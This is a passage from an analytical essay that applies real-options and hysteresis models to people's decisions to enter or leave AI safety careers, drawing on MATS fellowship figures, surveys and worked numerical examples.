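| Typical yearly movement at an estimate of 10% | Leave below | Join above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| 1 point | 8.0% | 13.1% |
| 2 points | 7.0% | 15.0% |
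| 4 points | 5.8% | 18.6% |
| 2 points, question settled in about 10 years | 6.9% | 15.8% |
| 2 points, question settled in about 4 years | 6.7% | 17.2% |

Two people with the same risk estimate, costs and values can sensibly choose different careers if they expect to learn different amounts. Someone at 12% who thinks no new argument or experiment will change her mind should join the field, while someone at 12% who expects the next few years of research to be revealing should stay out for now. Among people already in the field, those who expect to learn nothing more should leave soonest when their estimates fall.

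Suppose a person's current estimate is p. We can measure how much she should expect to learn by squaring each change in her estimate from now until she learns the truth, then adding the squares. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that if she updates correctly, the expected total is p(1 − p), whatever kind of evidence arrives.

For someone at 10%, the total is 0.09. An estimate that moves 2 points a year uses up 0.0004 annually, which adds up to less than a tenth of the total over 20 years. So if Ruth expects to know the answer in 20 years, either her estimate will typically move by much more than 2 points a year (6.7 points if the movement is spread evenly), or most of the news will come at once near the end. In the first case, the table would understate her band. The second case is closer to what many people fear from AI, and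 it changes the calculation in a different way.

### Short timelines

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that events settle the question, because a catastrophe happens or the danger clearly passes, and that the choice between the two careers no longer matters afterwards. Future years then count for less, as they would at a higher interest rate. The discount rate rises from 5% to 15%, and the expected wait until the question is settled is ten years. If the yearly chance is 25%, the discount rate is 30% and the expected wait is four years.

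The entry threshold rises from 15.0% to 15.8% in the first case and to 17.2% in the second, because a newcomer has fewer years in which to earn back what she paid to enter. The exit threshold falls slightly, from 7.0% to 6.9% and 6.7%, because someone who leaves also has fewer years in which to earn back the cost of leaving. (In Dixit's central case a higher rate raised the exit price, but leaving was free there.)

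So a person who expects powerful AI within a few years should be more reluctant to retrain for AI safety, if nothing else changes. But other things probably do change. With only four years left, a year of work now may matter more than on a longer schedule, so b may be higher. If b doubled to 20, break-even would fall from 10% to 5%, which is a bigger change than the two points a four-year horizon adds to the entry threshold. I expect the urgency to outweigh the shorter horizon for people who can start useful work at once, but not for someone who first needs three years of training.

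### If the benefit does not rise in step with the risk

The payoff bp − c assumes that a year of Ruth's work removes a fixed share of the risk, so doubling the risk doubles the benefit. This seems reasonable when her estimate moves between 5% and 20%, but it is doubtful for very high estimates. Some people's estimates are that high because they think the technical problem is close to impossible, in which case their own research on it would achieve little.

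One could instead make the benefit proportional to p(1 − p), which is small when catastrophe is either very unlikely or almost certain. If break-even is still 10%, there is now a second break-even at 90%. The problem becomes symmetric around 50%, so the band at the bottom has a mirror image at the top. An outsider who is nearly certain of catastrophe stays out, and a member who becomes nearly certain of it eventually leaves. In the simple model, a rise in a member's estimate cannot make her leave.

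The rule of one entry threshold also fails when a person can choose between kinds of involvement. *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects* (Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, 2003) studies an investor who can choose a small, cheap project or a large, expensive one. It corrects earlier work by Dixit, who had evaluated each project separately and picked the better one. Near the price at which the two projects are equally good, the investor should wait, because with a little more news she can learn which one to take. She takes the large project if the price rises far enough and the small one if it falls far enough.

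Suppose Ruth can either advise a safety organisation one day a week or retrain completely. If she first considers the field when her estimate of AI risk is between the levels that suit these two options, she may do best to wait. If mildly reassuring news then arrives, she takes the part-time role. To others, she would seem to have joined because she had become less worried.

### Uncertainty about more than the risk

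Ruth also has motives unrelated to risk, such as liking her colleagues or wanting interesting problems. If these stay constant, they reduce c, and her break-even estimate falls in proportion.

Other factors in a person's decision are harder to handle when they, like her risk estimate, are uncertain. She may not know whether she will be good at research, or whether the field will have more money in five years. Her decision then depends on at least two changing quantities, and the entry threshold for one depends on the value of the other.

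*Investment timing under incomplete information* (Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, 2003) studies a problem of this kind. An investor can see what a project is worth today but does not know how fast its value tends to grow, and she learns about the growth rate by watching the value. Her best policy is a boundary that gives, for each degree of confidence in fast growth, the value at which she should invest. That value never falls as her confidence rises, because optimism makes waiting more attractive.

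The right decision therefore depends on the past as well as on the project's current value. Two investors can face the same project at the same value today, and one should buy while the other waits, because they have learned different things about growth from different pasts. In this model, unlike in the standard theory, more volatility does not always make the option to invest more valuable. A likely reason is that volatility makes large gains possible but also makes the growth rate harder to learn.

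In Gierens and Neumann's model, the investor instead receives the project's profits year by year after investing. Her entry threshold lies between the one that would apply if she knew growth was fast and the one that would apply if she knew it was slow. The standard formula gives a lower threshold when growth is faster, so optimism about growth makes this investor enter *sooner*.

The two models differ in whether someone who waits misses out on the growth. If Ruth thinks that AI safety jobs will be better in five years and just as open to her, she should wait longer. If the growth comes from skills and contacts that she can build only inside the field, the same optimism is a reason to join now.

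The simple model also assumes that Ruth learns at the same speed in both careers. A researcher who works with AI systems every day may learn faster than someone who reads about them in the evenings. In the shopping model, the more quickly a buyer learns from using the product, the closer the worst outcome of buying comes to returning it and paying the fee. Joining is then partly a way to learn how large the risk is, and a short fellowship that is easy to leave could be worth taking at an estimate well below 15%.

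### People who update badly

The equation for p assumes that Ruth handles evidence correctly, but there is good reason to doubt that people do. Augenblick and Rabin used their result to test more than 3,000 forecasters, who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their estimates moved about 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others, which suggests that the tendency is a personal trait.

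The gap is far larger for wages. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied the same test to a nationally representative survey of expected earnings and found that expectations moved 518% as much as uncertainty fell. The paper's simulations suggest that errors in the survey answers probably don't explain the whole gap. Respondents also reacted more to offers that were better than expected.

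AI risk may be different from both, but I doubt people are better at it. The forecasters got regular feedback on how events turned out, whereas nobody has yet seen how AI risk turns out.

When a person's risk estimate moves too much, part of each swing will reverse, so if she knows this she should wait for an alarming week to pass before resigning from the bank. If she doesn't know it, she will also overestimate how much she has still to learn, because her past swings look like evidence of informative news, and this will make her band too wide. By the cube-root rule from the firm's problem, 20% too much movement would make the band only about 6% too wide. Movement at five times the proper level, as in the wage survey, would make it about 70% too wide, although the rule is rough for bands that large.

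This is almost impossible to detect in one person. Ruth went from 10% to 20% and back, which counts as movement of 0.02 with no reduction in uncertainty. Someone who updates correctly will sometimes do the same, even though it looks excessive. Under the simplest bound in Augenblick and Rabin's paper, someone who starts at 10% would need total movement of 1.8, or 180 swings of ten points each, before an observer could reject correct updating with 95% confidence.

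Even someone who updates perfectly can expect their risk estimate to fall for as long as they have career decisions left to make. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay described a person who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year until 2050 and no chance after that. With 24 years to go, this person's estimate is 21.4%, and after a year without a catastrophe it is 20.6%. The expected estimate is still 21.4%, because there is a 1% chance that it goes to 100%, but in that case there are no career decisions left to make. If Ruth holds this view, her estimate falls by almost a percentage point in every year in which she can still choose a job, and she can predict this. That makes joining less attractive at any given estimate, so both of her thresholds should be somewhat higher than in the model without drift.

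## What entry and exit cost in AI safety, and how many leave

The worked example used an entry cost of 1.2 years' sacrifice and an exit cost of 0.45 years', which put the entry threshold at 15% and the exit threshold at 7%. Both costs were made up, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. There is some evidence about what the real costs consist of, and one model estimates the entry cost in dollars. There is much less evidence about who leaves.

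### What it costs to get in

Lower pay is the most obvious cost, but it is a yearly sacrifice rather than a switching cost, because Ruth gives up the money every year she works in the field and stops giving it up when she leaves. A bigger yearly sacrifice raises both thresholds, while a bigger one-time switching cost moves them further apart.

The main one-off cost for many people is time without normal pay. Eighteen professionals interviewed while trying to move into AI safety had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as technology, policy and law. Most of them reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and fellowships, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. At $90 an hour, roughly the rate for a $180,000 salary, 300 hours are worth $27,000.

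Fellowships cover part of the cost of entry. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, offered its summer 2026 fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. The stipend alone is equivalent to about $65,000 a year, a raise for most students but a steep cut for a software engineer earning $200,000. About three quarters of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, so a newcomer can spend more than a year in temporary positions before looking for a permanent one.

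Some people would give up more income to enter AI safety than they have to. In an earlier survey of MATS alumni, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. The stipend in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month. The survey covered only people who took part, so the figure is weak evidence about those who stayed in other jobs because of the stipend.

The burden of moving is harder to estimate. MATS runs in Berkeley and London, with some remote positions, and it pays for fellows' flights. But a fellow's partner may have a job in another city, and their children may be at school there. Older candidates usually have more of these ties and more seniority to lose.

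Working in AI safety can also hurt a person's professional standing. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard's Kempner Institute, compares the suspicion that AI safety people can meet to how one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". This problem is probably shrinking, at least in universities, since Saphra also calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

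A few people avoid nearly all of these costs. In *Switching to AI Safety*, Irpan (2024) describes moving to Google DeepMind's safety team after eight years on its robotics team, partly because he needed a change. He gave up his place as one of the most senior people in robotics, but he had no months without pay, and he could presumably ask for another transfer if he changed his mind. In the model, someone like this has a narrow band and should respond to fairly small changes in his risk estimate.

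### MacKinlay's model of a mid-career move

In *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, MacKinlay works out when it is worth leaving a job to look for one in AI safety. His example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about a tenth of her income to charity. She has saved enough to search for six months, and if she finds nothing, she goes back to her old job.

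Searching costs Alice $50,000 a year in lost pay and prospects, so a failed six-month attempt costs $25,000. If she succeeds, she will be $78,000 a year worse off, including $18,000 in donations she will no longer make. She weighs this against the good the new job does, which MacKinlay measures by the size of the donation that would do as much good.

Let r be the number of applications she makes in a year, q the chance that any one of them succeeds, and S her yearly surplus from the new job, after subtracting everything she gives up. Let m be the yearly cost of searching and ρ her discount rate. Job offers then arrive at a rate of rq a year, and each is worth S/ρ. Searching pays if

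rqS/ρ > m

which means that the lowest acceptable chance per application is

q* = ρm/(rS)

How long her savings last affects how much she stands to gain or lose, but not whether the search is worthwhile. A higher discount rate raises q*, and MacKinlay suggests setting that rate by how many years one expects before powerful AI arrives. Someone who expects it soon therefore needs better odds to justify the search.

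For Alice, ρm/r is $690. That follows from, for example, two applications a month and a discount rate of a third, far higher than the 5% in Ruth's example. If she values a year of the new work at $100,000, her surplus is $22,000, and she needs a chance of about 3.1% per application to break even. Twelve applications with that chance give her a bit less than one chance in three of finding a job within six months, so she can be right to try even though she will probably fail. If her chance per application were twice as high, the attempt would be worth about $16,000 to her. If it were half as high, she would lose about $10,500.

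The $100,000 depends on Alice's estimate of AI risk. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and the value she places on the work changes in proportion to that estimate. At 15%, she needs less than a 1% chance of success per application. At 9%, she needs 5.8%, and at 8%, she needs about 35%, which hardly anyone has. Below 7.8%, applying isn't worthwhile at any odds.

MacKinlay's figures also give a rough entry cost for the two-threshold model. If Alice searches until she gets an offer, her average cost is $50,000 divided by the number of offers she can expect in a year. The table shows this cost for three sets of odds, at two applications a month, in years of her $78,000 sacrifice. The last two columns are original calculations that put these entry costs into Ruth's model, keeping the exit cost at 0.45 years and the typical movement in her estimate at 2 points a year.

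| Chance per application | Chance of a job within six months | Average search cost per successful move | In years of sacrifice | Leave below | Join above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | $21,000 | 0.3 | 7.5% | 13.3% |
| 3% | 30% | $69,000 | 0.9 | 7.1% | 14.5% |
| 1% | 11% | $208,000 | 2.7 | 6.6% | 17.0% |

Odds that are ten times worse raise the entry threshold by less than four points, as the cube-root rule for firms would suggest.

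With six months of savings and a 1% chance per application, about nine people in ten lose $25,000 without getting in, and the tenth gets in for less than that, so nobody pays the average in the bottom row. Those who fail never join the field, so a survey of people in it would miss most of the cost of entry.

If Alice gets the job, someone else doesn't, so her contribution also depends on the difference between her impact and theirs. MacKinlay shows that the size of this difference depends on how unequal the applicants are. If they are fairly similar, being hired is worth the average applicant's impact however many people apply, and for Alice that is too little to cover $78,000 a year. If a few applicants are many times better than the rest, being chosen over many others is evidence that she is one of them, and the move can be worth a lot.

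In that second case too many people apply. Each failed attempt costs the field about $18,000 a year in lost donations, but the hurdle an applicant faces is only $690. In one version of his calculation, the field would do best with about 30,000 applicants, while more than 400,000 would find it worth trying. Those totals shouldn't be taken literally for a field of a few thousand people, but extra applicants still affect the band because they lower everyone's odds and so move them down the table.

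The model sets a threshold for entry but not for exit, as simple models of job search do with the reservation wage. Once Alice is hired, she keeps her surplus indefinitely. If she isn't hired, she goes back to her old job, an assumption MacKinlay himself calls optimistic. Suppose she joins when her estimate is 10% and it then falls to 7%. On the figures above, the job now costs her $8,000 a year more than she thinks the work is worth. Whether she should leave depends on the cost of leaving and on whether she could return, and the model includes neither.

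### What it costs to get out

Some exit costs are the entry costs in reverse. Ruth would also have to start again below the level she would have reached had she stayed at the bank. Other exit costs come from having worked in the field. Spencer Greenberg, a self-improvement researcher whose team surveyed people in high-impact work, told 80,000 Hours that having something important to work on can give life meaning and connect people to a community through shared ideas. In a survey of MATS alumni, one wrote that without that community they probably wouldn't be as committed to a career in AI safety, and 63% had met a research collaborator through the programme.

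These ties probably make it especially hard to leave over a falling estimate of the risk. A member who leaves because she now thinks the risk is small has to tell her friends, more or less, that they are giving up too much for it, whereas one who leaves from exhaustion still agrees with them. If the ties also deepen with time, a member's exit cost rises every year and her exit threshold falls, even if nothing else about her changes.

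An employee who leaves an AI company may also lose unvested equity, shares she has been promised but receives only if she stays for a set period. Leaving just before the shares vest can cost her more than a year's salary, while leaving just after may cost her nothing until the next grant. Her exit threshold therefore changes with the vesting schedule. Equity also ties her to one employer rather than to the field, so it can stop her from moving to a nonprofit as effectively as to a bank.

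The difficulty of returning to the field also gives doubtful members a reason to stay, and it is probably growing. According to Transformer, applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. As the supply of well-trained newcomers grows, even an experienced researcher who leaves is less certain to be wanted back in five years.

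Engineers generally find it easiest to leave, because other employers want the same skills. A machine-learning engineer who has spent three years testing AI models for dangerous behaviour can get a job building them. But her time in safety may have slowed her progress as an engineer. One MATS alumnus thought they would have improved more by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder.

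Leaving is harder for people whose reputation exists only inside the field. The survey found that 68% of alumni had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as posts on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety research appears. An AI safety organisation will be interested in such a post, but a bank or a university department may not know how to judge it. Fieldbuilders are in a similar position, as are policy specialists who know one proposed law very well.

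So exit thresholds should differ a lot within one office. If the engineer and the fieldbuilder both join with a risk estimate of 15% and both later lower it to 8%, she may leave within the year while he stays.

### When the contract runs out

In the two-threshold model, a member stays until she decides to leave. But much AI safety work is done on fellowships, grants or contracts that end on a fixed date, and she has to leave then unless she finds another.

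The end of a contract narrows the band from below by raising the exit threshold. In the worked example, someone with a permanent job leaves at 7%, where being outside the field is worth 0.45 years of sacrifice more than being in it, which equals the exit cost. Someone whose contract ends has to find a new position to stay. She should look for one only if the advantage of being in the field, plus the exit cost she avoids, is greater than the cost of looking.

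If finding a new position would require 0.45 years of sacrifice, she should leave when her estimate is below about 9.4%. If it would require 1.2 years, as it does for a newcomer, she should leave below about 11.9%. These figures assume that the next job is permanent. Another one-year grant would be worth less to her, so the threshold for leaving would be higher still.

A contract's end can also push out people whose estimates of the risk haven't fallen and are far from any threshold. If someone puts the risk at 40% but their grant runs out and they have no new grant or job, they have left the field, at least for now. One MATS alumnus had been applying for years to any AI safety position that fitted their constraints. They had tried living on short-term grants but found it too stressful, and had begun to doubt that they would add much anyway.

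How common this is depends on how many members rely on temporary funding. In the survey, 29% of alumni were doing independent research, which usually means living on grants or savings. In an analysis of 647 participants from nine of the more advanced AI safety fellowships, including MATS, 21.5% had done another fellowship. About 12% had done one before and 11% did one after. The share who went on to another was 20% at ERA, a British programme, but only 7% at MATS. People may do a second fellowship for more training, or because they finished the first without finding a job and took the next temporary place on offer.

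### How many leave

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. The programme had taken 446 fellows by then, so about 90 would be doing something else. The 80% figure comes from an advertisement for the next cohort, in which MATS doesn't explain how it counted.

MATS documented its earlier survey better. It wrote to the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or the related problem of controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The total, 78%, is close to the later claim.

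But more than half the alumni didn't answer the survey. The share still in the field would be about 36% if all the non-respondents had left and about 90% if none had. People who have left seem less likely to fill in a survey about their AI safety careers, so 78% is more likely to be too high than too low.

Only one respondent (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Including two late replies would raise this to 3 of 74 (4.1%). The analysis of 647 fellows gives a similar figure, an informal estimate that about 30 of them (4.5%) worked at the leading AI companies outside the safety teams. These may be the easy exits one would expect from engineers, but some of these people never worked in safety after their fellowship and so had no safety job to leave.

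The share of people still working in the field is also the wrong measure for testing exit thresholds, because it doesn't distinguish people who changed their minds from those who never found a job or went back to finish a degree. One respondent, a postdoctoral researcher on an unrelated subject, still thought about alignment in their spare time but would count as having left in a survey about jobs.

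Even a perfect count of who stayed would be uninformative about exit thresholds this early. When MATS ran its survey, the first fellows had finished about two years earlier and the latest less than a year earlier. In the worked example, if no catastrophe is coming, only about 2% of the people who join with a risk estimate of 15% will have lowered it to 7% after two and a half years. If the example is roughly right, almost all of the fifth of fellows not working in the field left for other reasons or never got in. A retention rate of 80% after two years is compatible with an exit threshold of 7%, 3%, or none.

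In the 2026 survey that Greenberg describes to 80,000 Hours, 45% of respondents had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of the psychological challenges of the work. Each question had between 60 and 110 respondents, who worked on animal welfare and other causes as well as AI. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had been in their field for less than ten years.

The 45% is not an exit rate, because neither considering leaving nor cutting back to four days a week means leaving. The survey covered only people still doing the work, so it missed those who had already left. It was also about psychological difficulty, so it may have attracted people who had experienced it, which could inflate the figure.

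The survey does show fairly well that strain is a common reason to think of leaving. Of those who replied, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% reported burnout and 56% guilt. Few had a clinical disorder. Strain makes each year in the field a bigger sacrifice, so it raises Ruth's break-even estimate and both her thresholds, just as a pay cut would. If her sacrifice grew by half, her break-even would rise from 10% to 15%, and she might well leave without becoming any less worried about AI. One person arrived at a 2026 summer residency fairly sure of making a major life change to work on AI safety, but burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career.

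### Leaving an employer and leaving the field

Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon both resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and voiced alarm as they left. Resignations like these and the earlier ones from OpenAI make the news, but they are poor evidence about the exit threshold, since none of these people left because they had become less worried.

A dataset that tracks employers would record Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI as an exit, while one that tracks the field would still include him. A count of new hires would have missed Irpan, who joined the field without changing employer.

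The news is also unlikely to cover someone who left because their estimate of AI risk fell. A researcher who resigns in alarm has a reason to say so publicly. A researcher whose estimate has fallen from 12% to 6% has little to gain from an announcement and might lose friends over it, so she is likely to take a job elsewhere without saying why. The absence of public statements like "I left because I am less worried" therefore does not show that such exits are rare, since few people would make such statements even if the exits were common.

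The most important data for the model are the risk estimates people held when they joined and when they left, but none of these surveys recorded either. The MATS survey covered jobs, publications and plans, the analysis of fellows used their career profiles, and the 2026 survey concentrated on psychological difficulties. Occasionally someone writes an estimate down. One blogger, while taking an introductory course on AI safety, reported that their estimate had gone from 10% to 50% and that they had left their job hoping to find work in the field, but didn't say what their estimate was when they resigned.

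Filling this gap would require asking people for their estimate of AI risk when they join the field and every year after that, including after they leave. Asking only afterwards would not work, because someone whose estimate is now 30% may wrongly remember having had the same estimate when they joined. A fellowship could collect the first estimate by adding one question to its application form, although applicants might give the number they think the selectors want to see.

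## What the band does to the average estimate inside the field

Nobody has recorded members' risk estimates when they joined, so the band's effect on the field's average has to be worked out from an imagined candidate pool. Suppose the pool contains 4,000 people whose risk estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 40%, with 100 people per percentage point. Each person joins if their estimate reaches 15% and leaves if it falls to 7%, the thresholds from the earlier worked example. Their break-even estimate is 10%. Except where a source is named, the results below are original calculations from these made-up inputs.

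If switching were free, everyone with an estimate above 10% would be a member. The field would have 3,000 people with an average estimate of 25%, compared with 20% for the whole pool. So members would be more worried than the pool even without switching costs, because people who think the risk is small don't find the work worth its sacrifice.

With the band, the 2,500 people above 15% are all members and the 700 below 7% are all outsiders. Each of the other 800 could be either, depending on which threshold their estimate reached last.

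### Estimates that wander

Suppose each person's estimate moves up and down independently of everyone else's, with no trend and in steps of the same size throughout, and turns back if it reaches 0 or 40%. Individual estimates then change, but the pool as a whole stays evenly spread.

The gambler's ruin calculation gives the share of members at each point in the band. Someone at 10% has a three in eight chance of reaching 15% before 7%. At 11% the chance is one half, and each further percentage point adds an eighth.

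Those odds are about the future, whereas membership depends on which threshold a person's estimate touched last. Trendless wandering looks the same in reverse, so someone whose estimate is now 10% also has a three in eight chance of having touched 15% more recently than 7%. The share of people who are members therefore rises in a straight line with their estimate, from none at 7% to everyone at 15%.

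Half of the 800 people in the band are therefore in the field. These 400 have an average estimate of 12.3%, because more of them are near the top of the band. With the 2,500 people above the band, the field has 2,900 members and an average estimate of 25.4%, almost the same as with free switching.

The band barely changes the average because its two thresholds have nearly offsetting effects. It keeps out 156 people with estimates between 10% and 15% who would be members if switching were free, and keeps in 56 people between 7% and 10% who would have left. The headcount is the same as it would be with free switching and a single threshold of 11%, the middle of the band. In an evenly spread pool, the band raises the average noticeably only if its middle is well above break-even. With Ruth's thresholds of 5% and 20%, the average would be 25.9%.

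About one member in seven (400 of 2,900) has an estimate at which they would not join today. With Ruth's thresholds, the share would be more than one in four.

Members are 5.4 points more worried than the pool, and 5 of those points come from the break-even estimate alone. Evidence on the real gap is thin. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap is in the expected direction, but only ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship. The experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Studying the subject may make people worry more, in which case working in the field causes part of the gap.

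Public statements are also a poor guide to the field's average because the people who make them are not a random sample. SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research held with current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts and that those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say.

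A young field should have a higher average than an old one. If everyone above 15% has just joined and no one else has, the field has 2,500 members with an average estimate of 27.5%. Some of their estimates then drift down into the band, while other people reach 15% and join. If estimates typically move by 2 points a year, the field has about 2,725 members after two years and an average of 26.3%. A yearly survey of members would show the average estimate falling, even though the average in the pool had not changed.

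The straight line holds even if steps differ in size. If estimates move less when they are low, as Bayes' rule implies, people accumulate at the low end of the pool, but the share of members at each estimate stays the same. The line does depend on the pool staying in balance. People who update correctly eventually settle near 0 or 100%, so newcomers have to replace them. Because newcomers start as outsiders, the share of members in the band would be somewhat below the line.

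### A scare that passes

Some news reaches everyone at once. The example starts again with a new field, whose only members are the 2,500 people above 15%. If a scare raises every estimate by 5 points, the 500 people who were between 10% and 15% rise above 15% and join. For the moment, the field has 3,000 members with an average estimate of 30%.

When the scare passes, every estimate returns to its old value. The new members' estimates are again between 10% and 15%, which would not have led them to join but is high enough to keep them from leaving. The field therefore keeps its 3,000 members, a fifth more than before the scare, and their average estimate is 25%, which is 2.5 points lower than before.

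The result matches free switching only by coincidence, because a 5-point scare happens to draw in people exactly down to the break-even estimate. An 8-point scare would leave 3,300 members averaging 23.5%. Larger scares would leave no more members than that, since anyone who joins from below 7% leaves again afterwards. A 10-point scare would bring in 1,000 people, and 200 of them would go back to their old careers. In the worked example, entering takes 1.2 years of sacrifice and leaving takes 0.45, so those 200 would lose 330 years in total.

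A shift of 5 points is plausible. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. They had chosen to attend, and they gave their second answer at the end of the event, so the rise may not have lasted.

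Of the 89 audience members, 61% gave the same answer both times, 33% gave a higher one and 7% gave a lower one. The average answer rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. It fell by 4 points among the ten who called themselves experts, though only two of those ten changed their answer.

Fewer of the new members stay when a scare raises people's estimates unevenly. Suppose a third of the pool raise their estimates by 15 points and nobody else moves, so the average rise is still 5 points. Again 500 outsiders join, but 233 of them started below 7% and leave when the scare passes. The other 267 stay, about half as many as when everyone moved by the same amount.

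A scare's effect also fades as individual estimates wander. If two fields both start with 2,500 members and one goes through the 5-point scare, they differ by 500 people at first. If estimates typically move by 2 points a year, the difference falls to about 330 after one year, 180 after three and 100 after five, as both fields approach 2,900. If all news were shared, the difference would last until another large swing removed it.

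### People with different thresholds

Physicists met the same behavior in magnets, which stay partly magnetised after the field that magnetised them is gone. In 1935 the physicist Ferenc Preisach proposed a model in which a magnet consists of many tiny switches. Each one turns on when the outside field rises above an upper value α, turns off when the field falls below a lower value β, and otherwise stays as it is. The magnet's strength is the sum over all the switches that are on. In the notation of Mayergoyz and Korman (2021), in *Economic Hysteresis and Its Mathematical Modeling*, it is

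f(t) = ∬ μ(α, β) · γ(α, β)[u(t)] dα dβ

where u(t) is the outside field, γ is the position of a switch with thresholds α and β, and μ is the number of switches with those thresholds. If γ is 1 for a member and 0 for an outsider, f is the field's headcount.

In Preisach's model, switches with different thresholds all respond to the same input. The model also describes the pool of 4,000, whose members share thresholds but differ in their estimates, as long as news moves everyone's estimate by the same amount. Someone who normally estimates 12% joins once a scare has added 3 points and leaves if estimates fall 5 points below normal. Someone at 9% joins at 6 points above normal and leaves at 2 points below. Measured as shifts from normal, each person's two thresholds are 8 points apart, but their position depends on that person's normal estimate.

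In reality the distance between thresholds also varies, because switching costs do. In *On entry and exit in response to aggregate shocks*, Piscitelli, Grinfeld and colleagues (1999) extended Dixit's kind of analysis to a market in which firms have different sunk costs. They concluded that such a market shows *full hysteresis*: some of a shock's effect remains after the shock is over (*remanence*), and the market's current state depends on the "nondominated" extremes of past shocks, the highs and lows that no later and larger swing has overridden.

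For example, if a 5-point scare follows a 10-point scare, the smaller one adds no lasting members, because everyone it could have recruited for good has already joined. If the 5-point scare comes first, the 10-point scare would have recruited the same people anyway, along with others, so the final headcount is the same as if the smaller one had never happened. The headcount also depends on the deepest low since the highest scare, then the highest point since that low, and so on.

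Mayergoyz and Korman report that economists call hysteresis *weak* in a single firm and *strong* in a whole economy. A person's career shows only which threshold she touched last, while a field's headcount depends on a series of past highs and lows.

Suppose half the people in the pool have a narrow band and half a wide one. The first half join at 12% and leave at 9%, as an engineer who can easily find other work might. The other half have Ruth's thresholds of 20% and 5%. At the start, only people whose estimates are above their entry threshold are in the field. The table compares this pool with the original one.

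| Size of the scare | Everyone joins at 15%, leaves at 7%: members afterwards (average estimate) | Half narrow, half wide: members afterwards (average estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 (27.5%) | 2,400 (27.7%) |
| 2 points | 2,700 (26.5%) | 2,600 (26.7%) |
| 5 points | 3,000 (25.0%) | 2,800 (25.8%) |
| 8 points | 3,300 (23.5%) | 2,950 (25.2%) |
| 10 points | 3,300 (23.5%) | 3,050 (24.7%) |
| 15 points | 3,300 (23.5%) | 3,300 (23.4%) |

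In the original pool, an 8-point scare and a 15-point scare have the same lasting effect. In the mixed pool, the lasting effect grows with the size of the scare up to 15 points, the width of the wider band. A 10-point scare there adds 650 lasting members, 500 of whom have wide bands, so a large scare mostly adds people who find it hard to leave.

With a full spread of thresholds, the return is also gradual. Göcke and Matulaityte (2015), in *Modelling economic hysteresis losses caused by sunk adjustment costs*, model firms spread evenly over every possible pair of entry and exit prices. If the price rises by M from a level at which no firm is active, the number of firms that enter is proportional to M². If it then falls by a, the number that leave is proportional to a². So when the price has fallen halfway back, a quarter of the entrants have left, and the market has three times as many firms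 as it had at the same price on the way up. The total sunk costs of firms that enter and later leave grow with the cube of the price swing, so a swing twice as large wastes eight times as much.

Hardly anyone has tested the Preisach model on individual workers. Frydrych (2026), in *Worker Utility as Hysteresis*, applied it to 36,891 short-term job offers on a Polish gig platform. The model assumes that each worker accepts offers above one level, refuses them below a lower level, and repeats the last choice in between. Frydrych found that pay cuts reduced the share of jobs filled more than equal pay rises increased it. He considers this consistent with hysteresis but notes that establishing the cause would require a randomised price experiment.

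The finding only weakly supports the model. In Preisach's model, a further change in the same direction as the last one moves more people than a reversal does, so pay cuts should have a larger effect than rises only if pay has recently been falling. The method also estimates the average accepted and average rejected offers, not individual workers' thresholds. And a worker gives up far less by turning down a shift than by leaving a career.

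Mayergoyz and Korman limit their account to hysteresis in which only the input's highs and lows matter, not how quickly it moves between them. This assumption fits careers poorly, because someone may need eight months of applications to get a job in AI safety, and a scare that lasts eight weeks would be over before she was hired. The alarm of September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times covered as it broke in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), would have to last much longer than a news cycle to draw as many people into the field as the table suggests.

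The classical model also keeps everyone's thresholds fixed. Mayergoyz and Korman object that economies keep changing, and they propose a version in which the mixture of thresholds can change with the input. In AI safety, a scare could move thresholds in either direction. Donors might fund more jobs, which would lower entry thresholds, or so many people might apply that each applicant's odds of getting a job fell, which would raise them.

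Physicists can measure the mixture of thresholds in a magnet by raising and lowering the magnetic field around it in a controlled way. Mayergoyz and Korman point out that nobody can do this to an economy, so economists need data on individual firms. For AI safety, researchers would need data on individual members and outsiders.

### A pool shaped like a real survey

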